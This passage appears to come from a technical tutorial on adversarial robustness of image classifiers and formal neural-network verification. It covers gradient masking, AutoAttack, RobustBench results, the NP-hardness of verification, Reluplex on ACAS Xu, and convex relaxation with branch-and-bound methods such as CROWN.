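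The outer problem can also fail, as Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) showed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. On MNIST with ε above about 0.35, adversarial training from random weights hardly reduced the loss, even on the training images. Training at ε = 0.4 worked when it started from a network already trained at ε = 0.3. The resulting network correctly classified 98% of unaltered images and 90% of images attacked with 200 steps of PGD. A good solution by this measure therefore existed, but training from random weights did not find it. This is one of the clearer cases in which weight-space non-convexity reduces robustness.

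The 90% figure warrants some caution, because Shaeiri and colleagues also saw training appear to succeed with ε of 0.5 or more. Real success is impossible there, since an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and then no network can tell the digits apart. The search in those runs must have missed changes that make the network fail.

### Gradient masking

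A defence masks gradients when it leaves the failures in place but removes the slopes that a search would follow to find them. We can do this to the two-neuron example by rounding each input to the nearest tenth before it enters the network. The margin then changes only in jumps and is flat between them, so PGD makes no progress from any starting point, even though the network still fails at (1, 0), where the margin is −0.5.

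Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof that it would. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles the rounding trick. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but replaced the encoding with a similar function that has useful slopes when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training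 and to 30% with it, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The same method works on the rounded two-neuron network. If we treat rounding as leaving the inputs unchanged only when computing the gradient, PGD works about as well as before.

Other defences made the gradient random or unstable. One resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one version was of little use for attacking the next. Averaging the gradient over many random versions cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defence ran each image through a long procedure meant to remove the attacker's changes before classifying it. Its designers argued that nobody could compute a usable gradient through so many steps, but an attack using an approximate gradient reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

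Masked gradients often leave signs in the test results. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single big step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, and random sampling shouldn't find failures that a gradient search misses. In its designers' own tests, thermometer encoding did worse against an attack that didn't use the network's weights. Images made to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

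Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what the original paper had reported, though this does not prove that no attack can.

Each defence may need its own attack, which takes skill to develop. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could develop these attacks. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These rates date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

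### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would catch such mistakes without tuning for each defence. They traced many failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. With two classes, it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. In the first section's photograph, the score for "cat" was 0.3 higher than the score for "dog", so 1 − p is about 0.43 if we ignore the other labels. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it raises the difference to 300 and reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. PGD then stops, although the network is as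 easy to fool as before.

Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the third score in the cat example is 2.1, the ratio is 0.3/2, or 0.15, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. Their search also adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the radius and halves when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. The search then resumes from the best point so far.

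Their test, AutoAttack, runs this improved search once with each of the two losses and adds two different attacks. One searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The other, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients, so a flat region does not stop it in the same way. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 networks from published defences. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The variety of attacks was essential. On one CIFAR-10 network, the improved search left accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to zero with the new loss. Mądry and colleagues' networks held up much better, keeping accuracies of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, both within two points of the results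 of their own PGD tests.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Work on its components continues. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes a low-compute version of the self-adjusting search that is almost as effective as the high-compute one.

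### RobustBench and the best results as of 2026

AutoAttack became the standard test for the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench*. To keep out defences that merely make gradients hard to use, the leaderboard generally accepts only networks that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation loop on each input. The table shows the most robust network on each of three data sets.

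| Data set | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Accuracy under attack has risen steadily but slowly since Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%. The best CIFAR-10 entries reached 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. The current record dates from 2024, and when Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*, none of its 98 CIFAR-10 networks was newer.

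Sources from 2026 disagree about which network is best. Bunzel names MeanSparse, at 75.28%, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts the 73.71% network first. They probably differ because 75.28% is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence and uses the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved. It lists MeanSparse at 73.10%. Salvatore and colleagues note that any such figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it.

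Making a network robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust one scored 4 to 14 points lower on average, depending on the data set and the type of attack.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues described the 73.71% network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained it on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also fitted curves to many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power was available, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

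They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images. In a small study, about one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted, so the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. Even so, the gap between 74% and 90% on such small pictures has led some researchers to doubt whether language models can be made reliably robust to similar attacks with deliberately chosen inputs.

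## Why exact verification is computationally hard

Exact verification determines whether a failing input exists, which a failed search cannot do. But the work can double with each additional neuron, and there is strong reason to believe that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every network.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the region. Linear inequalities usually define both the region and the property. In the two-neuron example, the region is the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the property is m(x) > 0. The answer is either "proved" or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it answers every query given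 enough time.

ReLU makes such queries difficult because each neuron has two linear cases, on and off, so the two-neuron example has four on/off patterns. Across the inputs that produce any one pattern, the margin is a linear function. Linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can therefore quickly find the smallest margin for that pattern.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin | Smallest margin |
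|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | c − 2x1 | c − 2 |
| Positive | Negative | c − x1 − x2 | c − 2 |
| Negative | Positive | c − x1 + x2 | c − 2 |
| Negative | Negative | c | c |

With c = 2.5, the smallest margin is at least 0.5 in every row, which proves the property. With c = 1.5, each of the first three rows gives a counterexample.

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. We need to consider both states only for undecided neurons, which are those we cannot show to be always on or always off in the region. For example, if each input stays within 0.1 of its value at the point (0.5, 0), both weighted sums lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are on and a single linear program answers the query. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) notes that verification takes only polynomial time if we cap the number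 of ReLU neurons, even if the rest of the network grows.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Verification is NP-complete, like the training problem that Blum and Rivest studied. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved this in *Reluplex* (2017) using a puzzle called 3-SAT, and Bollig gives a textbook version of the proof in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). A 3-SAT puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and clauses that each list three different variables, any of which may be negated. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause has at least one true entry.

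The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If the three entries of a clause have values p, q and r, one neuron is enough to compute

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

A clause gives 0 if all three of its entries are 0. If one or more are 1, it gives exactly 1, because ReLU turns the negative totals into zero. An example from Sälzer and Lange has the clauses "A or B or C", "not A or B or not C" and "not B or C or D". If only A is true, all three clauses give 1. If only A and C are true, the second clause gives 0.

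The inputs of a network can also be fractions, however. If every input is ½, every clause gives 1 − ReLU(−½) = 1, so every puzzle would appear to have a solution. To prevent this, we add a term for each variable that detects fractions:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above ½, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues had used a different term, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), and required it to be at most ε, for some very small ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, so it excludes none of them. They repaired the proof with the negative of the term that is zero only at the two ends.

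We can now combine everything into one margin:

m(x) = [sum of ReLU(1 − p − q − r) over all clauses] + [sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables]

No term is negative when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause has a true entry. The network therefore makes an error somewhere in the region if and only if the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A fast method for answering every verification query would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

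The problem stays hard even if the verifier is allowed a small error. Suppose the puzzle has no solution, and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. At least one clause then has no true entry. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of s, the clause's term was at least 1 − s before rounding, and the fraction terms for those inputs added up to s. The margin is therefore at least 1 everywhere. A verifier that only had to distinguish a smallest margin of 0 from one of at least 1 would still have to solve the puzzle.

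The hardness depends on the margin being non-convex in the input. The clause terms are convex, so without the fraction terms, linear programming could minimise the margin in polynomial time. The fraction terms make the margin non-convex because they subtract a ReLU.

The hardness does not depend on depth, since this network has one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification remains hard if the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for narrow networks. Its proof encodes an assignment of truth values as a single input number, with one base-4 digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false.

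To show that the problem is NP-complete, we also need a quick way to check a candidate solution. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the counterexample and running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange objected that the counterexample might need too many digits to write down. They instead guess the on-off pattern, which can be checked with linear programming. They also show that if any counterexample exists, there is one of reasonable length.

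### What the theorem implies for trained networks

Unless P = NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of queries. The hardness proof builds its networks from instances of another NP-hard problem, so it does not show that trained networks belong to such a family. It also does not give a running time for any particular network. A trained network may be easy to verify because few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive within the input region, or because rough bounds rule out most activation patterns at once.

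Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists has to cover every pattern. Most complexity theorists believe that some true properties have no short proof.

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests verifiers on networks like those in the proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half with a solution and half without, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzles have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can show when a verifier gives a wrong one.

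Four of the 13 competing tools settled all 100 queries, with about 100 seconds for each query. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, so these tools cannot have tried them one by one. Three other tools found a counterexample for all 50 puzzles with a solution, but verified at most one of the 50 without a solution. Random puzzles of this size can be much easier than the worst case, so these results do not conflict with the theorem.

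### Encoding a neuron with a binary variable

Instead of listing the patterns ourselves, we can give the query to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take the first neuron of the two-neuron example, whose weighted sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2. Let y be its output, s an extra variable, and z a variable that must be 0 or 1. In the encoding that Sälzer and Lange describe, the constraints are

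x1 + x2 = y − s

0 ≤ y ≤ 2(1 − z)

0 ≤ s ≤ 2z

If z = 0, then s must be 0 and y equals x1 + x2, so the neuron is on. If z = 1, then y must be 0 and s accounts for the negative sum, so the neuron is off. The second neuron has its own three variables and the same bounds. If y′ is its output, a counterexample is any solution that also satisfies c − y − y′ ≤ 0.

The 2s in the constraints come from the bounds on the weighted sum. If these bounds are too tight, they exclude real inputs, and the verifier could then report a false property as proved. Bounds that are too loose still give the right answer but usually take longer. Solvers typically start by letting z be a fraction, which turns the query into an ordinary linear program. With z = ½ and x1 + x2 = 0, both y and s can be 1, so the solver has to consider an output of 1 from a neuron that really outputs 0. With bounds of −100 and 100, that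 false output could be as high as 50. The solver removes such errors by trying z = 0 and z = 1 separately, so loose bounds tend to produce more cases.

### Splitting only when necessary

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps all the equations satisfied but lets some variables lie outside their bounds at first, then repairs these violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and also lets their values temporarily violate the neuron's activation function. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that neuron's variables five times.

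In the two-neuron example, let b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2 be the weighted sums, and f1 and f2 the outputs. With c = 1.5, a counterexample needs f1 + f2 ≥ 1.5. The search could go like this:

1. All variables start at zero, so f1 + f2 is too small. Raise f1 to 1.5.
2. The first neuron's output is now 1.5 but its weighted sum is 0. Raise b1 to 1.5.
3. With b2 still at 0, the equations give x1 = x2 = 0.75.
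4. Both inputs are within bounds and both outputs match their weighted sums, so the search ends.

The counterexample is (0.75, 0.75), where the margin is exactly zero, and the search did not split either neuron.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on variables as it goes, and in this example that is enough to prove the property for c = 2.5. A counterexample would need f1 + f2 ≥ 2.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5 and both neurons must be on. But then the outputs add up to 2x1, which is at most 2, so there is no counterexample, and Reluplex doesn't have to examine the four patterns separately.

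Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons in larger networks was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors prevent a full guarantee.

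### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced it with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advice, which is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

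There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observe that this division, made for hardware reasons, also made verification easier. An earlier certification procedure had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

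The table lists the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The times are totals over all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
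| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
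| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

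Although the times are long, Reluplex examined only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, while each network has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. General-purpose solvers did much worse on eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds for each query. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, answered three of the eight in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split.

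The size of the region also had a large effect on proof time. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that one network's advice stayed the same when each input changed by at most a given radius. For one of the starting inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. We would expect this pattern if more neurons become undecided as the region grows.

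By 2026 the same benchmark had become easy for the best verifiers. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools settled every query, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved the property in each of the first 46 queries in less than three seconds per query. In 2017, Reluplex had needed about ten days in total for the 166 queries it could answer.

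Some of this speed comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, but the methods have also improved. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting any neurons, settled 92 of the 186 queries. The three tools that settled all 186 use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases only where the bounds are too weak to decide it.

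## Convex relaxation and branch and bound

A positive lower bound on the margin rules out failure in a region, and convex relaxation produces lower bounds quickly. When a bound is too low to settle the query, branch and bound splits the query into cases and bounds each one.

### Lower bounds from a larger set

Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two neurons in the two-neuron example, so that the margin is c − y1 − y2. The margin is linear in y1 and y2, but the problem is difficult because the set of values that x1, x2, y1 and y2 can take together is not convex. At the input (1, 1) the outputs are (2, 0), and at (−1, −1) they are (0, 0). The midpoint of these two points has input (0, 0) and outputs (1, 0), but the network's outputs at (0, 0) are both zero.

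A convex relaxation replaces the set of input and output combinations that the network can produce with a larger convex set. If linear inequalities define the larger set, linear programming can quickly find the smallest margin on it. This minimum is at most the true minimum, because the larger set contains every combination the network can produce. If it is positive, the true minimum is positive too, which proves the property. A negative minimum is inconclusive because it may occur at a point that the network never produces, but the verifier can run the network on the inputs at that point, which sometimes reveals a real counterexample.

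### Intervals and triangles

The simplest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both weighted sums in the example lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2. With c = 2.5, the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so they cannot both output 2 for the same input. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this case out because it does not track which inputs produce which outputs.

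The triangle relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's output y and its weighted sum z. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph. Together the three lines form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing that part of the graph. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives

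m(x) ≥ 2.5 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x1

The x2 terms cancel, and the lowest value is −0.5, at x1 = 1. This bound is better than −1.5, but it is still negative, so it doesn't rule out a failure. At (1, 0), the relaxation allows each neuron to output 1.5, while each really outputs 1. Running the network there gives a margin of 0.5, so the point is not a counterexample. With c = 1.5, the relaxation also has its minimum at (1, 0), but running the network there would reveal a real failure.

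### Splitting into cases

When the bound is negative, branch and bound picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. The table shows the whole proof for c = 2.5.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | Proved |
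| First neuron on | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | Split the second neuron |
| Both neurons on | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | Proved |
| First neuron on, second off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | Proved |

Three cases with positive bounds cover the whole square, which completes the proof. Checking three cases instead of four on-off patterns saves little here, but a single bound on a case with 20 undecided neurons can settle about a million patterns. The method is complete because every case becomes linear once the verifier has split all the undecided neurons. The number of cases can still double with each split, as we would expect from the hardness results.

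The choice of which neuron to split affects how many cases the verifier must check. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested two rules for making this choice. The first estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound and takes the best. The second shortlists the few most promising splits, computes a bound after each, and chooses between them using those bounds. Researchers were still looking for better rules when *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) appeared.

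A verifier can split the input region instead of a neuron, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes, and this works well when there are few inputs. A related method, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses linear constraints to shrink the region that a case has to cover. For example, the bound 0.5 − x1 is positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so any failure must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On that smaller region, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line of the triangle becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The margin is then at least 1.7 − 1.6x1, which is never below 0.1. This proves the property without splitting either neuron.

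### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every case is slow in a large network. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids the solver by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output with a straight line in that neuron's weighted sum. Use a line above the activation function if the output has a negative weight in the margin, and a line below it if the weight is positive.
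3. Write each weighted sum in terms of the outputs of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the region. Its minimum over a box of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the two-neuron example, the function is 0.5 − x1. Its value at the centre is 0.5, its coefficients are −1 and 0, and the radius is 1, so the bound is −0.5 again.

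To draw the lines in step 2, we need a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's weighted sum. CROWN finds these by the same procedure, starting with the first layer and treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. A loose bound on an early neuron gives a looser line, which loosens the bounds on neurons in later layers.

Zhang and colleagues could compute bounds for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, since it only needs one line above the curve and one below. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines to be parallel. Dropping that requirement let Zhang and colleagues prove safety for a radius up to 26% larger.

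### Tuning the slopes

CROWN uses a single line below each undecided ReLU, while the triangle has two. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Take a different margin on the same square, with z = x1 + x2:

0.5 + ReLU(z) − z/2

The expression 0.5 + ReLU(z) − z/2 equals 0.5 + |z|/2, so it is never below 0.5. If we replace ReLU(z) with its lower bound αz, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, the expression becomes 0.5 + (α − ½)z, and its minimum over −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 is 0.5 − 2|α − ½|. This lower bound is −0.5 when α is 0 or 1, and 0.5, the true minimum, when α = ½.

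The best slopes for a large network can't be worked out by hand, so the verifier computes how the bound changes with each α and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. This search might also stop too early, but every allowed α gives a valid bound, so the result would be looser but still correct.

### Using the constraints from a split

Splitting a neuron adds a constraint, such as z ≥ 0 for the "on" case. CROWN by itself cannot use this constraint, because its last step minimises over the whole box. In the "on" case, the margin above is 0.5 + z/2, and its minimum over the square is −0.5, at (−1, −1). But the neuron is off at that input, so the input doesn't belong to the "on" case.

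Wang and colleagues solved this with the kind of penalty that the first section used to bound x². They subtract βz from the expression, with β ≥ 0. Since z is never negative in this case, subtracting βz never raises the expression there, so the new minimum is still a valid bound. The expression becomes 0.5 + (½ − β)z, and β = ½ gives 0.5. This neuron didn't need splitting, because α = ½ was already enough, but the same thing happens in larger networks to neurons that a verifier must split.

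The penalties can also show that a case contains no inputs. Suppose x1 is at least 0.5 and both neurons of the original example are off. This requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding these gives 2x1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. If we add β times each weighted sum to the margin, we get 2.5 + 2βx1, which is at least 2.5 + β. This bound rises without limit as β grows, which can only happen if the case is empty.

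With the best α and β, the final bound matches the one from a linear program that includes the split constraints. It can be tighter, because Wang and colleagues also tune the bounds on earlier neurons, which linear-programming verifiers usually compute once and keep fixed.

These calculations suit graphics processors, which are fast at doing the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once. Propagating a bound consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and every case uses the same network weights, so one processor can bound a large batch of cases together. Linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise in this way. On standard robustness queries, Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among the cases is still a valid bound for the whole region. *GEAR* (2026) applies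 the approach beyond neural networks, using graphics processors to solve general non-convex optimisation problems.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Faster bounds are of limited use if the relaxation is too loose. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a limit, the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a large family of methods that relax each neuron's activation function separately, without considering the other neurons in its layer. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the full triangle for every undecided neuron and the tightest limits l and u that such programs can provide. In the two-neuron example the barrier is −0.5, and no choice of lines within the triangles can raise the bound above it.

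Duality doesn't get round the barrier. The dual approach leaves the ReLUs as they are, attaches a multiplier to each equation in the network, and searches for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, although this approach avoids any explicit relaxation, the best bound it can give is exactly the same as the best bound from the convex relaxation.

They computed the barrier for real networks to find out how much it matters in practice. This requires solving linear programs for every neuron, because each neuron needs its own limits l and u. They ran the programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

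The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The methods in it measure or bound the share of test images for which some change of at most ε per pixel makes the network fail. PGD gives a lower bound because it may miss failures. The relaxations give upper bounds because they may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the true share lies in the range shown.

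| Training | ε | Found by PGD | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against proved bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, at most 13.48% of the images can fail, but the best triangle bound leaves 26.41% unproved. At least 12.9% of the images were therefore safe, but no method in the family could prove them safe, however long it ran. The last network is different because it was trained to be easy to bound.

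Salman and colleagues also measured the largest radius they could prove safe. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or PGD training, it was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD found a failure. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all the networks. They used only ten images from each data set, and part of the gap could come from failures that PGD missed. But missed failures can't explain the first row of the table, where solving the problem exactly confirmed that most of the gap came from the relaxation.

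The barrier does not apply to branch and bound as a whole, because splitting removes triangles. But a loose relaxation requires more splits, so researchers have looked for relaxations outside the family.

### Tighter relaxations of a single neuron

One way past the barrier still treats each neuron separately. The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead relate the output to the individual inputs of the neuron. For the first neuron of the two-neuron example, their theorem gives two upper bounds:

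ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x1 and ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

Both bounds hold because each input lies between −1 and 1. The average of the two bounds is the upper line of the triangle, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, so the triangle is looser than the two bounds together. At (1, 0), for instance, the triangle allows an output of 1.5, while the second bound limits it to the true value, 1.

The second neuron similarly satisfies ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding this to the first neuron's bound of 1 + x2 gives a total output of at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This bound is exact and required no splitting.

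The drawback is that a neuron with d inputs can need as many as ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) upper-bound inequalities, where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d, rounded up. That is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 1.8 million for twenty. We rarely need more than a few of them, so the usual approach is to solve the problem with a short list, look for an inequality that the solution violates, add it and solve again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find the most violated inequality in time proportional to d. They also built a fast version that works by propagation, and in their experiments it proved more images robust than the best possible triangle method.

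*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) adapted a relaxation of this kind to graphics processors. Its solvers search over multipliers, any choice of which gives a valid bound. They reached better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time. Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so the paper's branch-and-bound method starts with loose bounds and switches to tight ones only when they seem likely to reduce splitting enough to justify the extra time.

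### Relaxing several neurons together

A second way past the barrier is to relax several neurons at once. In the two-neuron example, the weighted sums add up to 2x1, so they can't both be large. A relaxation that covers both neurons can therefore include the inequality

y1 + y2 ≤ 2

which holds for every input in the square. It gives a margin of at least 0.5 immediately. The triangle relaxation has to allow y1 = y2 = 1.5, because each value is possible inside its own triangle.

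An inequality like this is called a cutting plane. It holds for everything the network can do but cuts away part of the relaxation. Bound propagation can include it with a multiplier that works like β. For instance, y1 + y2 − 2 is never positive, so adding it to the margin 2.5 − y1 − y2 gives a valid lower bound of 0.5. Ladner and colleagues describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN now combines tuned slopes, split constraints and two methods for finding cutting planes. One of these methods, BICCOS, derives new inequalities from the branch-and-bound search.

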